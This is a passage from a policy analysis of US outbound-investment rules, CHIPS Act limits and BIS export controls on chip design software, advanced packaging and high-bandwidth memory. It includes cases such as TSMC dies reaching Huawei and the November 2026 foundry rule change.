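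The Treasury could reduce the problem by adding a performance threshold to the functional test, for example on how much data passes between the dies each second. That would exempt most camera sensors and keep AI processors covered. But companies could design products to stay below the threshold, and investors would need technical data that a Chinese packaging company might not have or be willing to share.

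## Investment bans on Chinese design-software and packaging companies

An American fund may not buy a private stake in a Chinese company that writes chip design software or does advanced packaging, even if the stake is tiny and the company uses nothing American. But it can usually buy the same company's shares on a stock exchange. The Treasury treats the two differently because it believes an active investor gives a company more than money.

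The bans originate in Executive Order 14105, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2023. Biden declared a national emergency over Chinese progress in technologies with military, intelligence and surveillance uses, and told the Treasury to restrict American investment in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Such an emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year. President Trump renewed this one in August 2025, according to the US Treasury.

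The Treasury's regulations (31 CFR Part 850) apply to deals completed on or after 2 January 2025. American investors can keep stakes they bought in Chinese companies before that date, but any further private purchase counts as a new deal.

### Which deals fall under the rules

A deal falls under Part 850 if a "US person" makes a "covered transaction" involving a "covered foreign person", and knows or should know that the rules cover the company.

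US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under American law, along with their foreign branches. The rules also restrict deals by foreign entities that US persons control, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). An American parent must report its foreign subsidiary's notifiable deals and take all reasonable steps to prevent prohibited ones. Americans who work for foreign funds may not "knowingly direct" a deal that the rules would prohibit for an American fund. For example, a US citizen who is a partner at a Singapore fund must stay out of the fund's decision on such a deal.

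Besides share purchases, the rules can cover an American's purchase of convertible notes, loans that give the lender a board seat or a share of the profits, joint ventures, and construction of a plant in China. They can also cover an American's investment in a foreign fund as a limited partner, meaning an investor who does not choose what the fund buys. The rules do not cover ordinary commerce, so an American chip company may still hire a Chinese company to package its chips, although export controls may restrict what the two can exchange.

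A covered foreign person is, in the simplest case, a Chinese company that engages in one of the listed activities. The Treasury treats a company as Chinese if it is organised in China, has its headquarters or principal place of business there, or is at least half owned by Chinese owners in total. A parent company elsewhere can also be covered if more than half of its revenue, profit or spending is attributable to its interest in such a business. Chinese start-ups often raise money through holding companies in the Cayman Islands, so without these tests an investor could avoid the rules by buying shares in the holding company instead.

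According to the Treasury Department, investors count as knowing a fact if they were aware it was highly probable, as in export law, or if they could have learned it through a reasonable inquiry. An investor who discovers only after completing a deal that it was a covered transaction has 30 days from then to report it.

The rules exempt several kinds of deal, most importantly investments in publicly traded shares, including those held through index funds. Limited partners are exempt if they commit no more than $2 million to a fund, or if the fund agrees by contract not to use their money for a covered transaction. Americans may also buy out all the Chinese owners' interests in a company, honour binding commitments made before 2025, and accept shares as part of their pay. A company may keep funding operations that its Chinese subsidiary already had when the rules took effect. The exemptions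 for shares and funds do not apply if the investor gets a board seat or other rights beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders.

### The activities Americans may not finance

Section 850.224 bans investment in any company that develops or produces EDA software for designing integrated circuits or advanced packaging. It also bans investment in companies that make equipment for high-volume advanced packaging or that package chips with advanced techniques.

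Investors only have to report investments in ordinary chip design and packaging, because the Treasury requires reports on technologies that "may contribute" to the threat and prohibits investment in those that pose a "particularly acute" one. It argues that more computing power helps a country develop sophisticated weapons and break codes. It adds that the governments it is concerned about can direct companies to obtain technology and force them to share it with the armed forces or security services.

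That explains why the Treasury restricts investment in chips, but not why it puts EDA software in the stricter class and leaves much chip design out. Its 2023 notice grouped EDA software with factory equipment as technologies that enable advanced chips, which may be the reason. An investor in a design house can find out roughly what its chips do, but an investor who helps an EDA developer improve its software helps every customer, including any that design military chips. The same is true of investment in a company that makes bonding machines for packaging plants.

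The export rules suggest that a second reason for the investment ban may be to keep China dependent on American EDA software. American companies can sell most of this software to China without a licence, but Americans may not buy private stakes in Chinese companies that are trying to replace it. A Chinese design house that uses Cadence's tools relies on a supplier that BIS can cut off, as it did for six weeks in 2025. A Chinese EDA company with American backing would weaken that threat.

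The ban on EDA investment has no technical threshold. It covers both a start-up whose only product checks layouts for simple power-control chips and one that writes routing software for 5 nm processors. An American may therefore fund the company that designs the power-control chips, reporting the deal within 30 days, but not the company that writes the layout-checking software.

The regulations also leave "electronic design automation software" undefined, so some companies are hard to classify. A developer of process-modelling software (TCAD) could argue that its program helps a foundry design a manufacturing process, not an integrated circuit. A company that designs ready-made circuit blocks and licenses them sells no software, so its investors probably only have to report their investments. A distributor that resells another company's tools neither develops nor produces them.

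### What investors bring besides money

The Treasury Department bases its case for banning American investment on the intangible benefits that come with the money, such as managerial help, introductions and access to markets. If Americans supplied only capital, a ban would make little sense, because China already has plenty, including large state funds for semiconductors.

Each of these would help a young EDA company, which has more trouble finding people and partners than raising money. It needs engineers who have built such tools before, most of whom have worked for the three large suppliers, as well as a first customer and a foundry willing to certify its program. An investor with long experience in the chip industry can introduce the company to them. Other investors and customers may also take that investor's backing as a sign that someone competent has examined the technology.

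American companies have invested in Chinese makers of chip design software. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Intel was among the backers of one such company, Primarius. Intel uses chip design software on a very large scale, so it could judge Primarius's product better than almost any financial investor could. The deal was legal, and it does not show how much expertise Intel passed on.

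Support for the Treasury's argument comes mostly from reasoning of this kind and from individual cases. When the Treasury proposed new rules in October 2026, Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said that capital could speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can" (Wiseman and Tang, 2026, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Associated Press). But a venture partner who sits on the board and recruits the chief engineer has far more influence over a company than a pension fund that owns a small share of a large one. The rules partly reflect this difference, since most exemptions are for investors who have little say in what a company does.

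Expertise can also reach Chinese companies without an investment. Part 850 does not stop an American engineer from taking a job at a Chinese EDA company, and it exempts shares received as pay. Chinese EDA companies have hired many former Synopsys and Cadence employees. Export controls cover any controlled technology those engineers bring with them, but not their general experience of building routing software or running a development team. The ban therefore blocks one of several ways Chinese companies can gain expertise, which leaves open whether it slows China much.

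### A venture stake in an EDA start-up

Suppose a venture fund in California wants to pay $5 million for 8% of a private company in Shanghai that is writing a placement and routing program. The fund is a US person because it is organised under American law, and it would acquire equity. The company is Chinese and develops EDA software, even though it has not sold anything yet, because the regulations define "develop" to include design and prototypes. The fund knows from the company's business plan what the company does. No exemption covers a private purchase of this kind, so the deal is prohibited.

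Part 850 would still apply if the investor reduced the stake to 1%, because it sets no minimum size for a direct purchase. It would also apply to a convertible note, because the rules cover rights to acquire shares later. If the start-up offered shares in a Cayman Islands holding company instead, the investor would check who owned that company and where it earned and spent its money. The rules would almost certainly cover a holding company whose only business is a Shanghai software developer.

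The fund could not send the money through a subsidiary in Hong Kong either, because it would have to take reasonable steps to stop the subsidiary from making the same deal. A genuinely independent fund in Hong Kong could make the deal, even with American limited partners, as long as no American directed the decision. Each American limited partner would need its own exemption. A partner that had committed $10 million, for example, would want a contractual promise that the fund would not use the partner's money in covered transactions.

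A start-up might design ordinary chips when the fund invests and begin selling its internal layout tools two years later. The first investment was notifiable, and the change of business does not make it illegal retroactively, provided the fund did not know of the plan. But the fund could not take part in the next private financing round. If the start-up runs short of money, the fund's stake may shrink as other investors buy new shares.

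### Listed shares in a packaging company

JCET, the largest Chinese packaging company, offers 2.5D packaging, which is a prohibited activity under the investment rules. An American pension fund can still lawfully buy JCET shares because they are publicly traded in Shanghai, and it does not have to report the purchase.

In most such purchases the money goes to another shareholder, not JCET, and the pension fund brings no contacts or advice. The exemption therefore fits the Treasury's argument about intangible benefits quite well. It fits less well with any aim of denying Chinese companies capital, because demand for a company's shares raises their price and so makes it cheaper to raise money by issuing more.

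The answer would change if JCET offered the fund a board seat, which goes beyond ordinary minority rights, or if the fund bought part of an unlisted JCET subsidiary that did advanced packaging. A separate sanctions programme bans Americans from buying even the listed shares of certain companies that the US government links to China's military or surveillance sector, including SMIC.

The same exemption applies to design software. Primarius listed in Shanghai in December 2021 and Huada Empyrean listed in Shenzhen in 2022, so Americans can own small stakes in both. The ban on design-software investment therefore mainly affects young private companies rather than listed ones.

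### Reports, penalties and investment flows

The Treasury's first penalty under the rules was for a small deal. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, an American company whose group includes the start-up investor Plug and Play, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a private Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the investment, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026).

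The fine was more than twice the investment, although the deal was legal and Amidi's only violation was failing to report it. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 (as adjusted in January 2025) or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so Amidi paid a little over half the maximum. Someone who deliberately breaks the rules can also face up to 20 years in prison. If a deal is prohibited, the Treasury can order the investor to sell the investment.

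The roughly 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, according to the Treasury Department. The count does not measure investment in EDA software or advanced packaging, because those deals are prohibited and a lawful one would ordinarily be exempt and go unreported. It also leaves out deals that investors abandoned because of the rules, which would be the best evidence that the bans work. The Treasury says it has been monitoring investments that may have been prohibited or that investors failed to report, but it gives no number.

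The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that American investors had joined 58 Chinese semiconductor deals from 2017 to 2020, or about 15 a year, more than double the number in the previous four years. Many American investors pulled back before the bans took effect. Sequoia and GGV, two of the most active venture firms in China, announced in 2023 that they would separate their Chinese businesses. Investors had other reasons to leave, including export controls, weaker Chinese growth and Beijing's restrictions on technology companies, and they had notice of the bans from the executive order. A fall in investment since January 2025 therefore could not be attributed to Part 850 alone.

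### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

Members of Congress had proposed limits on investment in Chinese technology since 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. In December 2025, Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of that year's defence bill. The Act gives the outbound investment programme its own statute, so the programme no longer depends on a president renewing an emergency. The law firm HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) sees the Act as evidence that both parties are worried about American capital going to countries of concern.

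On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed the regulations the Act requires, which would replace Part 850 with a new Part 851. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia would join China as countries of concern, and the programme would also cover supercomputing, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), the largest changes are the ban on investment in any AI system and the broad restrictions on biotechnology. Amidi's investment in Noematrix, which required only notification in 2025, would be prohibited.

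The proposal seems to keep the existing investment bans for EDA software and advanced packaging. Rhodium Group describes the semiconductor changes as an expansion and mentions no relaxation for either technology. *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the Treasury would keep the general framework and make modest changes to the technologies it covers. Most of the new provisions cover areas related to the two bans.

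| What the Chinese company does | Rules since January 2025 | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Develops EDA software | Prohibited | Apparently still prohibited |
| Packages chips with advanced techniques, or makes high-volume equipment for it | Prohibited | Apparently still prohibited |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Prohibited if the company stacks the dies; otherwise depends on its role | Prohibited by name |
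| Co-packaged optics | Depends on how the parts are assembled | Prohibited by name |
| Ordinary chip assembly | Notifiable | Notifiable |
| Testing only | Not covered | Notifiable |
| Equipment for ordinary packaging or testing | Not covered | Notifiable |

Stacking HBM already counts as advanced packaging, so naming HBM in an investment ban changes little for companies that do the stacking. It matters more for a company that designs the memory and pays another to assemble it. If that company's product falls below BIS's performance thresholds for processors, an investor today may only have to report the deal. A ban on investment in HBM as a product would apply regardless of which company performs which step.

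Co-packaged optics turn electrical signals into light inside the same package as a processor or network chip. Data centres usually do this in a separate module at the edge of the circuit board, and the signal loses energy on the way there. Moving the converter to within millimetres of the chip saves power, which is useful when thousands of AI processors work together. Whether such a package is "advanced" under the current rules depends on how the manufacturer joins the parts. A package probably qualifies if the converter shares an interposer with the chip, but probably doesn't if the converter is mounted beside the chip on an ordinary substrate. The proposal would prohibit investment in both kinds of package, as well as in optical components and chips that process light.

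The wider reporting duty would give the Treasury its first regular information about Chinese companies that only test chips or make machines for ordinary packaging. A maker of wire-bonding machines might be developing equipment for stacked dies, and a report would let officials notice this before the company reached volume production. However, investors would have to file reports on a large and mostly unremarkable part of the industry.

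Under the proposal, a notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the Chinese company, or any affiliate or subsidiary, is on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. An investor in a plant that packages chips for washing machines would therefore have to check the plant's owner and all of the owner's affiliates and subsidiaries. Rhodium Group also reports that the Treasury would cover companies whose management a Chinese person can direct by contract or other means, even if that person owns less than half of the shares. An EDA start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore but kept its engineers and founders in China would find it harder to attract American investment.

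American executives at foreign companies must already avoid directing prohibited deals, and they would also have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. For example, an American who runs a Taiwanese packaging company and approves an ordinary assembly venture in China would have to file personally. This could make foreign companies reluctant to let Americans make such decisions. Their competitors in Europe or Japan would remain free to invest, and Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

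The proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude many stock purchases, Wiseman and Tang report. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the United States should follow the principles of a market economy and stop interfering in normal business between companies.

The Act requires the Treasury to issue a final rule by 13 March 2027, which makes this programme harder to give up in negotiations than the licence requirement on EDA suppliers that BIS withdrew during the 2025 talks with China. The Treasury could still soften the final text or exempt particular deals.

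### Limits that come with CHIPS Act subsidies

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 restricts investment by companies that accept its subsidies for building chip plants in the United States. For ten years after the award, a recipient may not materially expand its chip production in China or another country of concern, and the Act counts packaging as production. If the company breaks its agreement, the Commerce Department can take back the full subsidy.

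Commerce Department rules issued in September 2023 bar a recipient from adding factory space that raises an existing plant's capacity by more than 5%. Plants that produce older "legacy" chips can grow by up to 10%, or by more if at least 85% of their output ends up in products used in the host country. A chip assembled with 3D integration never counts as legacy, regardless of the process used to make its dies. Unlike the Treasury's definition, Commerce's does not mention 2.5D assembly. The omission makes little difference in practice, because AI processors on interposers use FinFET transistors, which also disqualify a chip from legacy treatment.

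Several companies that won subsidy awards already packaged chips in China, including Amkor in Shanghai, Intel in Chengdu, Micron in Xi'an and SK Hynix in Chongqing. The Treasury's rules let an American company keep funding operations that its Chinese subsidiary had before 2025, so the subsidy agreement can restrict expansion more than the rules do. SK Hynix is a Korean company, not a US person, so Part 850 does not normally cover its spending in Chongqing. However, it accepted the subsidy agreement's ten-year limit in return for money to build an HBM packaging plant in Indiana.

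## Export controls on stacked memory, packaging equipment and packaging firms

BIS's export controls on advanced packaging rely mostly on numerical thresholds, unlike the Treasury's definition of the technology. The thresholds cover how much data a memory stack moves for its size, how many vias a memory die has, how fast an etching machine cuts and how many transistors are in one package. Exporters can check most of these figures before shipping.

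### High-bandwidth memory

For most of 2024, Chinese companies could not import the best AI processors, but they could import high-bandwidth memory (HBM) without a licence and mount it beside processors of their own. BIS restricted HBM in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), reasoning that China's AI processors relied on imported HBM and that a control would slow their production. Suppliers had to comply from 31 December 2024, four weeks after BIS released the rule, so buyers had some time to stock up.

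The new entry, 3A090.c, covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area of the stack or its package

A stack of SK Hynix's HBM3, for example, delivers 819.2 GB/s. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, each die stores about 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, so a 16-gigabit die measures about 100 mm². Dividing the stack's bandwidth by that area gives a density of about 8.2 GB/s per mm², four times the limit.

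The table compares other kinds of memory. The HBM2E figures, including the estimated area, come from The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China*. The HBM3E bandwidth comes from Micron's *HBM3E product brief*, and the HBM3E row assumes the same range of areas as HBM2E.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Approximate area | GB/s per mm² | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone memory (LPDDR5X) | 68 GB/s | 170 mm² | 0.4 | No |
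| HBM2 (2016) | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | Yes, with a possible exception |
| HBM2E | 461 GB/s | 100–125 mm² | 3.7–4.6 | Yes |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 100 mm² | 8.2 | Yes |
| HBM3E | 1,200 GB/s | 100–125 mm² | 9.6–12 | Yes |

BIS said that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit. BIS limited bandwidth per unit of area because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to avoid. Memory makers could have sold smaller stacks, each below the limit, and designers could have used more of them at little extra cost. An HBM3 stack cut to half the size and half the bandwidth would still have a bandwidth density of 8.2.

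SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM mainly in South Korea, but BIS can still restrict it under the foreign direct product rule because the companies use American technology to make it. Suppliers need a licence to ship HBM to China or to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. BIS presumes it will deny a licence to a Chinese company and approve one for a foreign company's site in China, as long as neither the foreign company nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

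BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets suppliers from the United States or certain allied countries ship older memory stacks, with a density below 3.3, to a packaging plant in China without a licence. By the figures above, HBM2 qualifies but HBM2E does not. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly from the supplier, which must ship it straight to the plant. Plants that also make advanced-node chips do not qualify.

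The remaining conditions depend on who owns the plant. If its owner is American, allied or Taiwanese, the plant must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the designer. Any other plant, such as one owned by JCET, must send the finished devices back to the memory supplier, which counts the stacks in them. If the count differs by more than 1% from the number shipped, the supplier must stop and investigate, and report the case to BIS within 60 days if it cannot explain the gap. BIS expected only ten such reports a year. Whoever owns the plant, the finished device must normally fall below BIS's thresholds for AI processors.

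The HBM entry covers only memory sold on its own. Once a manufacturer mounts HBM beside a logic die, BIS classifies the whole device by its main function. If that is processing and the processor is slow enough, the device may need no licence, however good its memory is. SemiAnalysis reported in April 2025 that companies had used this gap to supply Huawei, using weak solder to mount Samsung HBM2E beside a cheap logic die so that a buyer in China could heat the device and remove the memory.

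### Counting vias in a memory die

BIS also restricts supplies to Chinese factories that could make HBM dies. Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a licence to send almost anything subject to the EAR to a Chinese factory they know makes "advanced-node" memory. For working memory (DRAM), BIS first set the limit at an "18 nm half-pitch", a measure of how closely the memory cells are spaced. In December 2024 it replaced this with limits on cell area and storage density taken from an industry roadmap.

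Those figures turned out to be too narrow. The roadmap described a theoretical 18 nm die, and the dies that factories actually made at that level had larger cells and stored less. BIS widened both limits six weeks later in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and added a third test. A DRAM chip is now advanced if it meets any one of these:

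- a cell area below 0.0026 µm²
- a storage density above 0.20 gigabits per mm²
- more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs) per die

BIS probably wanted a TSV test because a die made for HBM can fall below the density limit even when ordinary memory from a similar process exceeds it. SemiAnalysis puts the density of an ordinary SK Hynix DDR4 die at 0.296 gigabits per mm² and that of the company's HBM3 die at 0.16. The HBM3 die is less dense because its through-silicon vias take up so much room. The cell-area test probably still covers SK Hynix's die, but it might not cover one that a Chinese factory made with an older process.

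The threshold of 3,000 vias also separates HBM from other stacked memory. Samsung said in 2016 that its HBM2 had more than 5,000 vias per die, over 36 times as many as its stacked DDR4 server memory, which works out to about 140 per DDR4 die. A manufacturer could try to design an HBM die with fewer than 3,000 vias, but many of them carry data or power, so the die would lose some of the bandwidth that makes HBM useful.

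### Which packaging machines need a licence

The December 2024 rule also added two kinds of packaging machine to the control list. One etches the holes for through-silicon vias (TSVs), and the other exposes the buried ends of the vias in the "reveal" step. Most other machines a factory needs to stack dies are not on the lists, even after BIS revised them in January 2025.

| Step | Country-wide licence requirement for China |
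|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Yes, if the machine cuts more than 7 µm of silicon a minute, varies by no more than 2% in depth across the wafer, and makes holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide |
| Filling the holes with copper | None specific to TSVs |
| Grinding and polishing the wafer | No |
| Exposing the ends of the vias | Yes, if the machine has several independent power and gas sources, corrects for uneven wafer thickness, and detects when it has reached the vias |
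| Joining dies with microbumps | No |
| Hybrid bonding | No |

The entry covers an etching machine only if it meets all three conditions. BIS chose the 10:1 ratio because it believed this distinguished the vias in advanced packaging from those in older products. The speed and evenness requirements limit the entry to machines good enough for mass production. The samples described earlier, 110 µm deep and 12 µm wide, have a ratio of about 9:1, just below the threshold, so a machine that could not exceed that ratio would need no licence under this entry. The entry also covers parts specially designed for a controlled machine, which matters to Chinese plants that already own one.

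BIS reviews applications for TSV etching machines case by case unless another rule, such as an end-use control, also applies. A Chinese packaging plant that makes camera sensors could therefore get approval.

BIS did not explain why it left out bonding machines. It may have been reluctant to restrict machines that also make ordinary products. A control on bonding machines would also have needed more help from allies, because American companies are much stronger in etching than in bonding. An older entry, 3B991, covers some bonding machines but, like 3D991 for ordinary EDA software, does not by itself require a licence for China.

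The end-use controls fill part of the gap. A supplier needs a licence to send even an unlisted American bonder to a Chinese factory if it knows the factory is making DRAM dies with more than 3,000 vias. The rules are less clear for a separate company that buys finished dies and only stacks them. In October 2023 BIS exempted packaging steps that do not change a chip's technology level, and joining dies does not change their cells or the number of vias in each. Unless BIS has put such a company on the Entity List, it could probably buy the bonder.

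In February 2026, AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* argued that significant gaps in US export policy on memory were helping China catch up. Bonders, which the controls omit, are a plausible example. A Chinese memory maker that has an etching machine, whether made in China or imported before the controls, can try to buy the rest of a stacking line abroad.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die made by TSMC, Reuters reported. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export rules. TSMC found that the die matched a chip it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the bitcoin-mining equipment maker Bitmain. It then stopped deliveries to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied having any business relationship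 with Huawei.

In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cited government officials who said TSMC had made more than two million of these dies. Reuters reported the following month that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Since October 2023, BIS had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. But a foundry that ships bare wafers may not know what the finished product will contain. BIS noted that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. It also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the performance limits. Customers could also avoid the warning sign by ordering a die with just under 50 billion transistors and having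 another company combine it with other dies.

In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nm or below to Chinese customers, according to Reuters. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule for all foundries and packaging companies, and at about the same time it added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List.

### The January 2025 presumption

Under this rule, foundries and packagers must presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted AI processor designed for data centres. The presumption applies only to foundries and packagers, so a shop that resells a phone does not have to prove anything about the chip inside.

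BIS chose to rely on facts that someone in the supply chain can verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager knows which dies it put in the package. The customer's word is not enough unless BIS has reason to trust the customer. A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in three ways.

The first depends on whether the designer is on BIS's published list of 33 approved designers, which includes Nvidia, Apple, MediaTek and Sony. A foundry may accept an approved designer's data sheet if it shows that the chip is below BIS's limits on "total processing performance" and on that performance divided by die area. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, which is the main limit.

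Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries could also vouch for their own chips without being on the approved list if they gave the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry reported to BIS every quarter. Since 13 April 2026, a designer has kept this status only for 180 days after applying to join the list. The vetting form includes questions about whether any party seems to be paying too much and whether the final destination is a freight company.

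The second way is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside China and other D:5 countries, and attest that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The third is for one of 24 approved packaging companies, such as ASE, Amkor or Samsung, to make the same statement. The third way has no location requirement, so an approved company's plant in China would apparently qualify. JCET cannot join the list because its headquarters are in China.

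For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule omits 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake.

Foundries and packagers can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. This usually gives too high a figure, because no chip is packed that tightly throughout. If the result is above the limit, they can make a better estimate by running design verification software on the layout file. They then add up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in the package, leaving out memory and any dies made with older processes.

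### Two dies that pass alone and fail together

Suppose a designer outside the approved list orders a die of 200 mm² on a process that fits 100 million transistors into each square millimetre. The die counts as 20 billion transistors:

200 mm² × 100 million per mm² = 20 billion

If the package contains one such die, an approved packager can attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the foundry can treat the chip as unrestricted. With two of these dies, the total is 40 billion and the packager cannot attest to that. The package would still fail in 2029, even without HBM, because the count must be below 40 billion. The foundry would then need a licence wherever BIS requires one for AI processors.

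The packager therefore has information that the foundry lacks, because a foundry that ships wafers of 20-billion-transistor dies sees the same product in both cases. BIS's previous warning sign would not have helped, since even the finished package has fewer than 50 billion transistors.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have vouched for its own design. Huawei's dies measured about 665 mm². TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 91 million transistors into a square millimetre, so each die would have held about 60 billion transistors, twice the limit. TSMC would have needed a licence even if it did not know who the real customer was.

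The presumption works only if the packager tells the truth about the final product. A designer could have an approved company package each die separately and then combine the packages on one circuit board. The links between the packages would be slower than those on an interposer, so the product would lose much of the benefit of advanced packaging, but it might still be useful for AI.

### What changed in November 2026

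Under the January 2025 rule, a Chinese company could still use a transistor count to get a chip made abroad, or order through a new subsidiary in Southeast Asia. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS reduced the options for designers from countries where AI processors require a licence. BIS said this would give the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

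The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The two options based on transistor counts no longer apply if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil or any of three country groups that together include China, Russia and several Middle Eastern states. This account comes from *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026), a report by the Korean trade newspaper ETNews.

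| Designer based in | Ways to clear a chip from January 2025 | Ways to clear a chip now |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Germany, Taiwan and many other allied economies | Data sheet or transistor count | Data sheet if approved, or for 180 days after applying; transistor count |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil | Transistor count, or a data sheet if approved | Data sheet if approved |
| China | Transistor count | None, so the foundry or packager needs a licence |

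The change affects far more than AI processors. Xiaomi's XRing O1, a phone processor that TSMC makes on a 3 nm process, has 19 billion transistors, so TSMC or an approved packager could previously clear it. If ETNews describes the new rule correctly, TSMC now needs a licence to ship it to Xiaomi. The performance limits have not changed, but a Chinese designer no longer has an accepted way to show that its chip is below them.

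Korean companies worry about losing business. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. ETNews reported that the transistor-count options had mainly served small and medium-sized design houses without BIS approval. Previously, a Singaporean start-up could have Samsung make its chip and Nepes package it, then ship the product without a licence. It now has to apply for approval first, and Samsung and its packaging partners may lose the order because of the delay.

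TSMC and ASE face the same restriction, so it does not put Korean firms at a disadvantage to their Taiwanese competitors. Korean firms may lose some orders to Chinese foundries, which do not apply US rules to customers in Southeast Asia. BIS could limit these losses by approving small designers quickly. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, but the rule already applies.

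### Equipment makers in allied countries

Many of the best bonding machines come from outside the United States. Besi in the Netherlands makes hybrid bonders, and EV Group in Austria makes machines that align and bond whole wafers. ASMPT in Singapore and Hanmi Semiconductor in South Korea sell machines that join dies with microbumps. Disco in Japan is the leading maker of wafer grinders.

If BIS added bonders to its list, it would still have to decide whether to apply the control to foreign companies such as Besi and EV Group. In December 2024 it extended its jurisdiction to some foreign chipmaking equipment that contains even one chip made with American technology, a condition that almost any modern machine meets. But it exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and Austria. Besi and EV Group could therefore keep selling to most Chinese customers unless their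 own governments stopped them or BIS withdrew the exemption.

Some exemptions are conditional. For one group of less advanced machines, BIS requires a licence for certain shipments from allied countries without equivalent controls, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). An allied government can therefore either adopt its own controls or leave its companies to apply for US licences.

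South Korea and Singapore did not get the general exemption. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains that both are part of the equipment supply chain but had not matched US controls, so their companies need US licences until the two countries do. Germany had also resisted matching the controls but received an exemption. Rhodium Group thought the United States might later revoke it.

Allied governments have several reasons to hesitate. Their companies would lose sales in China, and the governments may not share the American view of which machines matter. Their legal powers also differ, as *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) discusses. EU members, for example, share a list of controlled goods, and a government that wants to restrict more has to add its own controls on grounds such as public security. The Dutch government did this for lithography and some deposition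 machines in 2023, and Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment the same year. Both focused on the machines that make wafers and left most bonding equipment unrestricted.

### Korean memory and Taiwanese know-how

BIS has more leverage over memory than over bonders because it has listed HBM and does not exempt Korean suppliers. SK Hynix leads the HBM market, according to Wang's *Export Controls and HBM*. SK Hynix and Samsung both run large memory factories in China that need American approval to receive advanced equipment, so both have a strong reason to comply.

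Compliance also costs Korean companies little while memory is scarce. The Next Platform predicted that HBM denied to China would go to Nvidia, AMD and other makers of AI processors. If demand outside China fell, the companies and their government would have more reason to ask for exceptions.

Taiwan matters mostly because of what its engineers know. TSMC had about 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity when Wang wrote about the December 2024 controls. Experienced engineers and detailed process instructions are valuable because a Chinese company could legally buy many of the same machines and still struggle to join large dies reliably.

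In December 2023, Taiwan's government put advanced packaging that combines different dies on its list of national core technologies. Anyone who illegally obtains trade secrets in the listed technologies for China can face five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million). In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to supply either with controlled goods, regardless of US law.

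## The strategic case for restricting these inputs, and the objections

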